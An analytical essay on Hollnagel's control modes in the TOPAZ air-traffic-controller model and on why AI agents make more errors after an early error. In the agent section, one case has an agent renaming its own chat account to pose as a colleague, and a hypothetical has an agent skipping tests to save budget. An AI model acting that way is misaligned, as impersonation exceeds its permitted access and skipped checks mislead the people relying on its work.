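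The simpler version loses an important part of Hollnagel's account, in which the modes are different ways of choosing the next action. The simulated controller follows the same priority list in both modes, so switching changes how quickly and how well she does each task, but not which task she does next.

### One run by hand

The following run shows how a single mistake can lead to a switch in control mode. The task durations are rounded averages from the laboratory's later simulations, but the events and thresholds are invented. The controller becomes opportunistic when three tasks are waiting, not counting radar watching, or when she has made two corrections in two minutes.

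| Time (seconds) | What happens | Tasks waiting | Corrections in last two minutes | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | She gives aircraft B a turn meant for aircraft A | 0 | 0 | Tactical |
| 13–27 | She answers a pilot's question while B starts to turn | 0 | 0 | Tactical |
| 27–34 | She scans the radar and sees B leaving its lane | 0 | 0 | Tactical |
| 34 | She starts telling B to return | 0 | 1 | Tactical |
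| 35 | Another controller calls | 1 | 1 | Tactical |
| 37 | A pilot asks a question | 2 | 1 | Tactical |
| 39 | Another aircraft needs a clearance | 3 | 1 | Opportunistic |

Without the mistake, she would have been free to take the call at 35 seconds. She would have interrupted it at 39 seconds to give the clearance, leaving only the call and the question waiting, and would have stayed in tactical mode. The correction took only six seconds, and the mistake wouldn't have changed her mode if the same three tasks had arrived a minute later.

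### Two ways of switching back

At 40 seconds, the controller finishes the correction and starts on the clearance, so the queue drops from three to two. Whether she now returns to tactical control depends on the rule for switching back.

Corker, Blom and Stroeve (2005), in *Study on the Integration of Human Performance and Accident Risk Assessment Models*, compared TOPAZ with Air-MIDAS, a simulation of human performance that Corker had worked on. Air-MIDAS switches modes at fixed thresholds. TOPAZ uses hysteresis, so the threshold for switching back differs from the one for switching down. Many thermostats work this way, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep starting and stopping at 20.

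With a single threshold of three, the controller in the example is opportunistic for one second. She gives the clearance carefully in 13 seconds, takes the 28-second call, answers the question in 14 seconds, and returns to the radar at 95 seconds.

Now suppose that she switches back only when nothing is waiting, and that haste cuts the clearance to 10 seconds and the call to 20 (the threshold and both times are invented). She finishes the call at 70 seconds and returns to the tactical mode as she starts on the question. She returns to the radar at 84 seconds, 11 seconds sooner than with the single threshold, but she gave the clearance in the opportunistic mode. If her chance of error is 1 in 100 in that mode and 1 in 1,000 in the tactical mode, hysteresis made a second mistake ten times as likely.

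If she makes that mistake, she could see the result on her next scan and start a second correction at 91 seconds. That makes two corrections in two minutes, so she becomes opportunistic again even though her queue is empty. With a single threshold for corrections, she recovers at 154 seconds, when the first correction is two minutes old. If she had to go two minutes without a correction, she would recover at 211 seconds.

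Hysteresis therefore makes mistakes more likely to cluster, as Hollnagel's loop requires, though hurrying also shortens the queue. Hysteresis is plausible in real controllers, since someone who has been looking around the display at random may need time to rebuild a picture of the traffic. But a programmer might also add it just to stop the simulated controller from switching modes every few seconds.

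To test whether real controllers show hysteresis, researchers could raise the number of waiting tasks from none to five and bring it back down, holding each level for several minutes. Controllers who stop checking read-backs at three tasks on the way up should start again as soon as the queue falls below three if they have a single threshold, but with hysteresis they would still skip checks at two tasks, and perhaps at one.

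Comparing the outputs of Air-MIDAS and TOPAZ can't answer this question, because the models differ in much more than their thresholds. The modes in Air-MIDAS correspond to Rasmussen's skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. Air-MIDAS also simulates fading memories and models visual, auditory, cognitive and physical capacities separately. TOPAZ represents these more crudely.

Corker and colleagues connected Air-MIDAS to TOPAZ, using a scenario in which one aircraft taxis across a runway while another is taking off. They used Air-MIDAS to adjust how quickly the pilots in TOPAZ braked, how often they looked for traffic and how long each look took. The adjustments lowered the estimated risk from 8.0 to 4.4 collisions per billion take-offs for a crossing 2,000 metres from the start of the runway, but only from 13 to 12 for a crossing at 500 metres. Neither the braking times nor the intervals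 between looks depended on the pilot's mode, so the results provide little evidence about switching between modes.

### Safe spacing and detection times

Blom and colleagues used their controller model to work out how far apart two lanes of opposing traffic should be. All the aircraft fly at the same height, 3.6 an hour enter each lane, and none has a collision avoidance system on board. The safety target is at most 5 accidents per billion flight hours.

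| What the controller does | Spacing that meets the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no radar control) | About 58 km |
| Reacts only to automatic alerts | About 40 km |
| Watches the radar, without alerts | About 24 km |

Radar watching helps more when the lanes are further apart, because the controller has more time to notice a stray aircraft before it reaches the other lane. The most dangerous deviations were sharp turns, which in the model come from wrong clearances and errors in the aircraft's flight plan. At a spacing of 24 km, these turns carried 15 times the risk of the slower deviations that come mostly from faulty equipment.

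The three spacings show the value of watching the radar, but they don't test the switching rule, because Blom and colleagues compared three ways of controlling traffic without varying the rule for changing mode. They could have tested whether switching matters by keeping the controller in one mode throughout, with the same average error rate. If the safe spacing had stayed at 24 km, the result wouldn't have depended on Hollnagel's idea.

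They also compared how long the simulated controller took to notice an aircraft well off course with measurements from a 1973 Eurocontrol report. The times agreed quite well, but the 1973 data include very few detection times above 150 seconds, and these rare long delays add a lot to the risk.

This agreement doesn't test the switching rule either. The 19-subtask and six-task versions both fit the data, although only one of them lets the controller do several things at once. Data that fit two such different models probably can't distinguish between two switching rules.

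Simulations that the laboratory published in 2002 suggest a more specific reason. The simulated controller watched the radar only when no other task was waiting, so it was in the tactical mode for 99 percent of the time it spent watching. The detection times therefore tested how well the model represents a tactical controller and barely tested the opportunistic mode.

In the same simulations, the controller was opportunistic for 19 percent of the time spent on ordinary clearances and 47 percent of the time spent coordinating with other controllers. Coordination took 28 seconds on average, long enough for other tasks to pile up. Together, these opportunistic periods made up about 12 percent of the controller's total working time.

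The figures also suggest that past failures rarely caused a switch. A controller who had made too many corrections would stay opportunistic for a while and watch the radar in that mode even with nothing waiting, but this can have happened for at most 1 percent of the time she spent watching. The queue must have caused nearly all the switching, and corrections added little to it because they took up only about 2 percent of the controller's time. The program contains Hollnagel's full loop, but the part that starts with a failure hardly operated in these runs.

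### How far the risk figure could be wrong

Blom and colleagues warned that their risk curves were good only for comparing arrangements. In 2002 the laboratory tried to estimate how far the figures were from reality. It separated bias, which makes the estimate consistently too high or too low, from uncertainty, which means the true value could lie anywhere in a range.

Most of the important biases made the simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic. For example, the model had no automatic alerts and no collision avoidance systems. At a spacing of 25 km, where the simulated risk just met the target, the laboratory judged that the real risk was probably 4.5 times smaller, with a 95 percent range from no smaller to about 55 times smaller. After this correction, a spacing of about 18.5 km was enough to meet the target.

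Nurdin (2002), in *Mathematical Modelling of Bias and Uncertainty in Accident Risk Assessment*, explains that the laboratory's method corrects for modelling assumptions by using expert judgement to estimate their effects. He also describes a rival method that leaves out the errors from such assumptions because its developers knew of no way to evaluate them. A rough judgement is more useful than leaving the errors out, but the accuracy of the 95 percent range depends on how well the experts judge them.

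The laboratory also listed the 14 numerical settings whose uncertainty mattered most. Only the amount of traffic and the chance of a wrong clearance in the opportunistic mode had a significant effect. The chance of a wrong clearance in the tactical mode had a minor effect. A rough calculation shows why. If 19 percent of clearances come from an opportunistic controller who is ten times as likely to make a mistake (the tenfold difference is again invented), about 70 percent of wrong clearances come from the opportunistic mode. The result can therefore depend largely on an error rate that is very hard to measure.

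The switching thresholds aren't on the list. If the laboratory varied them and the risk hardly changed, even perfect accident statistics would give little evidence of whether the thresholds are right.

### Whether the model tests the theory

Grant hoped that simulations would be easier to test than general theories, and the controller model does make Hollnagel's account more specific. Once its thresholds have values, the model predicts how many waiting tasks will make a controller start to skip read-back checks, and recordings of real controllers could prove that prediction wrong.

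A simulation can also correct people's intuitions. In *Human Performance Modelling for Accident Risk Assessment of Active Runway Crossing Operation*, Stroeve and Blom (2005) describe a TOPAZ study in which pilots and controllers estimated how well each could prevent a runway collision. They overestimated the tower controller's contribution because it was hard to work out in their heads who would react first. In one simulated case, a pilot taxied onto the runway crossing without realising it. If nobody was watching for traffic, about 890 in 10,000 such cases ended in a collision. With both pilots watching, the figure was 2.3, and adding the controller reduced it only to 1.7.

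But the numbers in these models come partly from experts. Stroeve and Blom list expert interviews as a source, along with observation and real-time simulation. For the controller model, Blom and colleagues relied on human factors experts for the details of mode switching. If the experts already believe that busy controllers become careless, the simulated controller will become careless when busy. The simulation can show what follows from this belief, but it can't provide evidence for it.

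Brooker (2002), in *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems*, warns against "over-elaborate" risk models, whose settings nobody can reliably estimate from the data they are likely to get, and against "magic black box" calculations that decision-makers can't follow. He was writing about a plan to let pilots keep their own aircraft apart, but his objections also apply to the TOPAZ controller. The model of controllers watching the radar has about 100 settings, about 20 of which describe the controller.

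Accident records can't show whether those settings are right. Brooker points out that if no accidents happen in some period, then at 95 percent confidence the true average for a period of that length could still be as high as three. TOPAZ counts a collision as two accidents, so the target of 5 accidents per billion flight hours means 2.5 collisions. Confirming it would take 1.2 billion flight hours without a collision. At Brooker's assumed figure of a million flight hours a year for British en route airspace, that would take 1,200 years.

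The switching rule is much easier to test than the risk figure, because controllers give clearances all day. Researchers could use radio and radar recordings to count the waiting tasks, recent corrections and missed read-back errors. They could set the thresholds using half the recordings, then test whether the model predicts the other half better than a model in which errors simply increase with the length of the queue. Until somebody does this, the sceptics have the stronger case on the evidence. The program is a precise statement of one version of Hollnagel's theory, but its results don't show that the theory is true.

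### The two missing modes

Blom and colleagues left out the strategic mode because the controller they were modelling, who talks to the aircraft, works with a separate planner. But even this controller can sometimes prevent a queue, for instance by dealing with routine requests before a busy period. In the model, though, ordinary tasks arrive at random however well she plans. She can recover by working through the queue or waiting for her corrections to drop out of the two-minute count, but she can't gain time by looking ahead. With only two modes, the model also can't be used to test whether people pass through the modes in order.

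Leaving out the scrambled mode limits how far the simulated controller's performance can decline. However long the queue becomes, she still takes the most urgent task first and makes errors at the same fixed rate. This could matter a great deal because the safety target is so strict. Suppose that a controller panics once in 10,000 hours, and that one panic in 1,000 ends in a collision (both figures are invented). With 15 aircraft under her control, 10,000 hours of work cover 150,000 flight hours. Panic alone would then cause about 13 accidents per billion flight hours, more than twice the target, even though nearly every controller would work an entire career without such a collision.

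## AI agents that make more errors after an early error

The simulated air traffic controller makes more mistakes when busy because Blom and colleagues wrote a rule to that effect. Some AI agents also get worse after a mistake, although nobody wrote such a rule for them. Researchers can study why by changing what an agent did earlier and running the next step again, which is impossible with people.

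An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. At each step, the model reads the goal and a record of the run so far, then writes its next action. A program carries out the action and adds the action and its result to the record. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write this as a rule in which the next action depends on the goal and the whole history. The model normally doesn't change during a run, so its only memory of what it did is the record and any files it has saved.

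In one reported run, an agent was looking for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It identified the problem at step 5 and reopened the site at step 8. After this repair, the record still contained the wrong click and everything that followed from it.

### Three reasons why long tasks fail

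The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often on long tasks is a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail at the next step. If this chance is the same at every step, whatever happened before, long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps.

Another explanation is that a mistake leaves something wrong in a file, a running total or the agent's beliefs, and later steps build on it. The agent can do all of those steps correctly and still end up with the wrong result.

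The remaining explanation is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the text it is reading. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. If this is right, a mistake can lead to more errors even after the agent has repaired the damage, because the mistake is still in the text.

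Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, nearly isolated the effect of a spoiled state. Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning first, processed 400 ledger records one at a time and had to number each answer. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one line in the model's history so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model's numbers were still 10 too high after 16 to 20 more steps, because it was correctly adding 1 to the wrong number. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

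### A task of 100 steps

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Self-conditioning doesn't change this figure, because it has no effect until the first mistake. If that mistake is fatal, the agent's accuracy afterwards doesn't matter.

The explanations lead to different predictions when the agent can repair mistakes. Suppose, in an invented example, that it repairs 80 percent of its mistakes and the rest ruin the task. If its accuracy stays at 99 percent, 0.2 percent of steps produce a mistake that it doesn't repair, so it completes a 100-step task 82 percent of the time (0.998^100).

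Now suppose that its accuracy drops to 95 percent after the first mistake and stays there, because the mistake remains in the record even after the repair. From then on, 1 percent of steps produce a mistake that ruins the task. The chance of success has two parts:

- The agent makes no mistakes: 0.99^100 = 36.6 percent.
- The agent makes at least one mistake and repairs them all: 100 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99^99 = 29.6 percent.

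The total is 66 percent. The gap widens in longer tasks:

| After a mistake | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt is over | 37% | 13% |
| The agent repairs 80% of mistakes and stays 99% accurate | 82% | 67% |
| The agent repairs 80% of mistakes but is only 95% accurate from then on | 66% | 35% |

The middle row also has a constant hazard, at 0.2 percent per step, so an agent can have a constant hazard and still repair most of its mistakes. In the bottom row, the hazard starts at 0.2 percent and rises towards 1 percent as more runs have had their first mistake.

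Real agents seem to repair fewer mistakes than this. Duan and colleagues collected 1,403 errors that agents made on desktop and web tasks, and found that the agents recovered from 54.8 percent of the desktop errors and 32.8 percent of the web errors. With a repair rate of 55 percent, the chance of completing 100 steps is 64 percent if accuracy stays at 99 percent after the first error, and 48 percent if it falls to 95 percent.

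The speed of repair also matters if a contaminated state gets worse with time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which, at each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. About 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs the state, and about 60 percent survive if it has a 25 percent chance of repairing it at each step.

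The harm from self-conditioning depends heavily on whether each further mistake adds to it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case where it does. If a step fails at rate q when everything before it is correct, and each earlier error adds c to that rate, the average failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). If q is 1 percent, the failure rate at step 100 is 2.7 percent when each error adds 1 percentage point, and 49 percent when each adds 4. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, so it only shows how quickly errors could multiply.

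### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) reports the main experiment on self-conditioning. The researchers chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failure would be a failure to carry out simple instructions. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

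All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of runs would have had no mistakes by then. Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn separately, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This measure excludes errors carried over from earlier turns, but it still fell as the runs went on.

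Models also get worse as the text they have to read gets longer, so falling accuracy alone doesn't show self-conditioning. In Serval's ledger task, for example, the model's error rate at recognising records it had seen before rose from 0.19 to 1.1 percent per step after step 200, partly because the records repeated later had first appeared much further back. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although it had never done so without the block.

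To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of text length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The text was equally long in each case, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

When the history was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further fall "sharp" and show it in graphs rather than giving a single figure. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so nearly all of their fall came from errors in the history.

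The experiment shows that wrong answers in the history cause later errors in this task. It is weaker evidence of how much harm one mistake does, because the researchers varied the share of wrong answers, and an agent that is right 99 percent of the time would usually have only one or two wrong answers in a history of 100 turns. The example above may therefore assume too large a drop, from 99 to 95 percent, after a single mistake.

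*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) later found much the same in a different kind of task, by altering a model's own earlier statements in a long answer. The model went on to make more errors when more of those statements were wrong, and also when the text was longer, even if the share of wrong statements stayed the same. Errors throughout the earlier text had about twice as much effect as errors in the last ten statements. If this is typical, an agent can't remove the effect just by getting the next few steps right.

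### Larger models and models that reason first

Larger models made fewer mistakes in the running-sum task, could keep going for more turns and coped better with long texts, but they were no less affected by their own errors. Sinha and colleagues tested three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). All three, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, became less accurate as the share of earlier answers that were wrong rose. In the researchers' graphs, this effect, called self-conditioning, increases with model size. They suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from the text in front of them, including runs of mistakes.

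Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, some models learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When the Qwen3 models did this, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

This could have two causes. Training with rewards may make a model less inclined to continue a text in the most likely way. The reasoning from earlier turns was also no longer in the text, so the model approached each turn more or less afresh, and the researchers saw that it didn't refer back to its earlier answers. Two other results suggest that what the model reads matters. Models that didn't reason first also did better when they could see only the most recent turns. Asking ordinary models to think step by step, with their earlier reasoning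 left in the text, didn't stop self-conditioning.

Asking the Gemma3 models to check their earlier answers helped at first, but the checking took up so much text that they reached their length limit sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

The good result for reasoning models may not fully carry over to practical work. In the running-sum task, a model could do well while paying little attention to its earlier answers. A programming agent halfway through a job has to read the code it has already written and rely on what it has found out, so it can't protect itself from its earlier mistakes by ignoring its earlier work.

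### Errors in more realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had already annotated. The runs were on test tasks from GAIA (questions that require research with tools), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They looked for runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed, and estimated that roughly 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, 48 percent in ALFWorld and 33 percent in WebShop were similar to self-conditioning.

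They caution that judging which steps are correct is subjective in these tasks. In one of their WebShop examples, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have done so because its earlier failed searches were in the text, but it may also have had no better idea and would have done the same with a clean history. The three percentages are therefore better read as the share of failures in which self-conditioning could have played a part.

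The same problem affects most evidence from ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues cite an older result for GPT-4, which eventually succeeded with 90.5 percent of its code edits, but with only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and the second, just as weaker operators in a control room fail more often whether or not they have just failed. Wang and colleagues also cite a better comparison by Wilson Lee (2026), which used repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models. After a tool call that departed from the standard route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Differences between tasks or models can't explain this increase, but the first departure may have put the agent in a situation where the standard next call no longer made sense, which would be a spoiled state rather than self-conditioning.

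Some evidence points the other way. Duan and colleagues studied agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. The agents recovered from the second error 76 percent of the time if it was of the same type as the first, compared with 47.5 percent if it was of a different type. The record of the first repair may have shown the agent what to do. However, the sample is favourable because it includes only agents that had already recovered once. Some types of error are also easier to fix than others, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the text an agent reads can contain successful repairs as well as mistakes, and models probably learn from both.

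Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 20.6 percent of those in which they recovered from none, and 18 percent of those in which they recovered from only some. A single error left uncorrected seems to account for most of the drop in completion, as the spoiled-state explanation would predict.

### Half-lives

The best-known evidence for a constant hazard comes from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent's "50 percent horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

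Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard fits these data roughly as well as METR's more complicated curve. If the hazard is constant, the horizon is a half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. It should complete 80 percent of tasks about a third as long as its horizon, or 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

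Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second conclusion is doubtful, because an agent that repairs most of its mistakes can also have a constant, though lower, hazard, as the 82 percent case above shows.

A constant hazard also fit the data less well than it first appeared to. METR found that the task length for 80 percent success was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, whereas a constant hazard implies a ratio of about 3. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that used the more flexible Weibull distribution. Its parameter k equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard declines. In this analysis, k was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6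 for most agents, and was 0.37 for people.

A declining hazard would mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, which is the opposite of what self-conditioning predicts. But the decline may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. In an invented example, half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.1 percent per step and the other half 3 percent. An agent then completes 58 percent of 50-step tasks and 48 percent of 100-step tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the second figure would be 58 percent squared, or 34 percent. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to decline because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones.

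Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever the curve for tasks of different lengths suggests a declining hazard, tasks with constant or rising hazards could also have produced it. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases.

Zhao's solution was to run the same task repeatedly. If the hazard is constant within each task, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once. This holds even for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the hazard rises during a task, two short runs are easier than one long run. In the earlier example with self-conditioning, the agent has a 44 percent chance (66 percent squared) of completing the 100-step task twice, but only a 35 percent chance of completing a 200-step task.

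In METR's first set of data, the results for all five of the strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, pointed to a rising hazard. For these models, the evidence is against both Ord's original view and his revised one. In the second set, the results for three of the five strongest models that allowed the most careful comparison also pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were only estimated, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising hazard.

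Even a rising hazard wouldn't prove that errors cause further errors. Zhao compared different tasks and had to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The hazard would also appear to rise if two-hour tasks were more than twice as difficult for an agent, perhaps because there is more to keep track of.

### Agents that collapse in long simulations

Some of the most striking failures occur in very long simulations. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had some runs that went off course. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

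These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its record, which makes lost memory a less likely explanation but doesn't settle which of the others is right. An agent that misreads a delivery schedule has a false belief, and its later decisions about stock may follow sensibly from that belief. A loop looks more like self-conditioning, because the agent repeats what it has already written. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to correct the belief and leave the record alone, or the reverse.

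Wang and colleagues describe a case from a simulated software company in which a single false belief had lasting effects. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent's performance collapsed because it never questioned a few early mistakes, not because it kept making new ones.

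This seems to be a common pattern. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs from teams of agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The model may have misjudged some runs, and because all of the runs failed, they can't show how often agents notice an error and go on to succeed.

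*ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents on survival in a simulated world, found a similar weakness. Most agents eventually recovered when the simulation returned an explicit error, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when they got no sign that something was wrong. Over long runs, they lost track of details they had read earlier and left out the last steps of a procedure. Ten agents managed all three steps of farming, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal.

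### What still holds in late 2026

Today's strongest models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for three-dimensional worlds where each event must trigger the next. On chains of 13 steps, the scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Fable 5.1 working through Anthropic's Claude Code tool, were about a fifth of their scores on short chains. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex tool, so the program around a model can matter a good deal. But longer chains are also harder tasks, so these scores don't show that early errors caused later ones.

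Models can now complete long chains of steps, however. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 99 percent accuracy per call, it would have had a 14 percent chance of succeeding, and it needed 99.65 percent for an even chance. To make individual operations more accurate, the researchers had the model repeat them and compared the answers. The result is good evidence that long tasks aren't bound to fail, but weak evidence about self-conditioning, because the effect has little chance to appear in a run with hardly any errors.

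Nobody seems to have repeated the altered-history experiment of Sinha and colleagues on the newest models. Their finding that increasing model size doesn't eliminate self-conditioning comes from 2025 models that answered without reasoning first. Many current agents do reason first, so the result for the Qwen3 reasoning models is probably more relevant, though it comes from a single, very simple task. Self-conditioning may be a much smaller problem for current agents than for the models in which researchers discovered it.

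Spoiled states will probably remain a problem for longer. Better reasoning helps an agent only if the agent rechecks its beliefs, and agents rarely did so in the runs that Wang and colleagues collected. Newer models recover more often. In the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9 percent, which still left about a third of its errors in place.

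Researchers could measure the two effects separately in a realistic task by making four copies of a programming agent's run just after it introduces a bug. They would leave the first copy unchanged. In the second, they would fix the code but leave the record of the mistake, and in the third, they would remove the mistake from the record but leave the bug. In the fourth, they would fix the code and remove the mistake from the record. If fixing the code alone returns the agent to its normal accuracy, the spoiled state caused the extra errors. If the agent keeps making more errors than usual until the mistake is also removed from the record, it is self-conditioning.

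## Whether time, goals and feedback govern AI agents as they govern people

Hollnagel's loop depends on failures using up time. An agent's failures use up resources too, so the same loop could in principle occur in an agent. But self-conditioning and spoiled states can make an agent's later steps worse even when it has plenty of time left. No published study seems to apply Hollnagel's model to AI agents, so the parallel is an inference from research done for other reasons, mostly to make agents cheaper or more reliable.

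### What an agent can run out of

The people running an agent may limit its steps, its tool calls or the tokens it writes. The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), which the record of the run gradually fills. Some tasks also have a time limit. An agent can be short of one of these and have plenty of another. Opening a long document uses one tool call and a lot of context, while thinking for ten minutes uses many tokens and no tool calls.

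A failed step uses up budget whether or not the agent notices the failure. Suppose an agent has 50 tool calls for ten repairs, and each repair takes four calls, including one to run the tests. It has ten calls to spare. If the first repair fails and takes four calls to undo and four to redo, the agent has two to spare. If the same thing happens with the second repair, it is six calls short. It could make up the difference by skipping the tests on the remaining eight repairs, but that would make further failures more likely, as in Hollnagel's loop.

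The loop requires the agent to track how close it is to its limit. An agent that doesn't will work as carefully as before until the program cuts it off, before it has made the last repairs. Its early failures still prevent it from completing the task, but its control never drops.

Designers also decide the consequences of a failure. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) has a rule that a failed tool call uses up tokens but doesn't count towards the limit on tool calls. Nobody can set the consequences of a control room operator's failures in this way. In many agents' tasks, the situation also stays the same while the agent thinks, as with the broken pump, which gets no worse during failed repairs. In others, delay can do harm, and *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory where a late answer can ruin a cell culture.

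### Whether agents notice a shrinking budget

A language model has no internal clock and can judge time only from the text in front of it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. In one run, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a question. It thought for 10 minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

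The agents were much better at estimating afterwards how long a run had taken, as long as the record contained timestamps. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4, mostly because of errors about very short runs. An agent's subjectively available time therefore depends largely on what its designers display, so experimenters can manipulate it much more easily than a person's sense of time.

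Agents also tend to underestimate what they still need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models working on four kinds of task without a limit. They then replayed each run to the same model. At each turn, the model saw a summary of what it had used so far and either estimated how much more it would need or declared the task impossible. For every combination of model and task, estimates were more often too low than too high. In runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

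This is nearly the opposite of panic. The agents resemble the gas operator who believes she has more time than she does. But the models made their estimates after the runs, so the study can't show that optimism changed what they did.

AI agents can do worse under a deadline when they aren't shown how much time is left. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The program deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute. Pairs that knew only the total time reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also displayed the seconds remaining, they reached one in 97 of 300. With a limit on turns instead of time, the same model reached a deal in at least 98 percent of negotiations, so it was able to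 bargain well.

### What agents do when the budget looks short

If Hollnagel's account applies to agents, those that know they are short of time should plan and check less. In the negotiations, agents that saw the countdown reasoned about as much per message as the others (67 tokens against 65) and made offers of almost the same value, but they were much more willing to accept an offer. This is weak evidence against the account, because the program counted only spoken words against the time limit, so the agents gained no time by reasoning less. They did shorten their spoken messages by about 6 percent.

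Tool calls are a better test, because checking uses them up. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, added a counter of used and remaining calls to an agent's record. They tested it on 500 software problems with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 calls. The agent solved 36.8 percent of the problems without the counter and 55.4 percent with it, using about 46 calls on average in both cases.

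A simple version of Hollnagel's account would predict the reverse, since reminding an agent that its budget is shrinking should reduce its control. But Hollnagel also allowed for people who misjudge their time, and an agent without a counter may plan for more calls than it has left. With a limit of 60 calls and no counter, the agent solved 53.2 percent, so the counter helped about as much as ten extra calls. The counter also came with advice on how to use tools when the budget was high or low, which may explain part of the gain.

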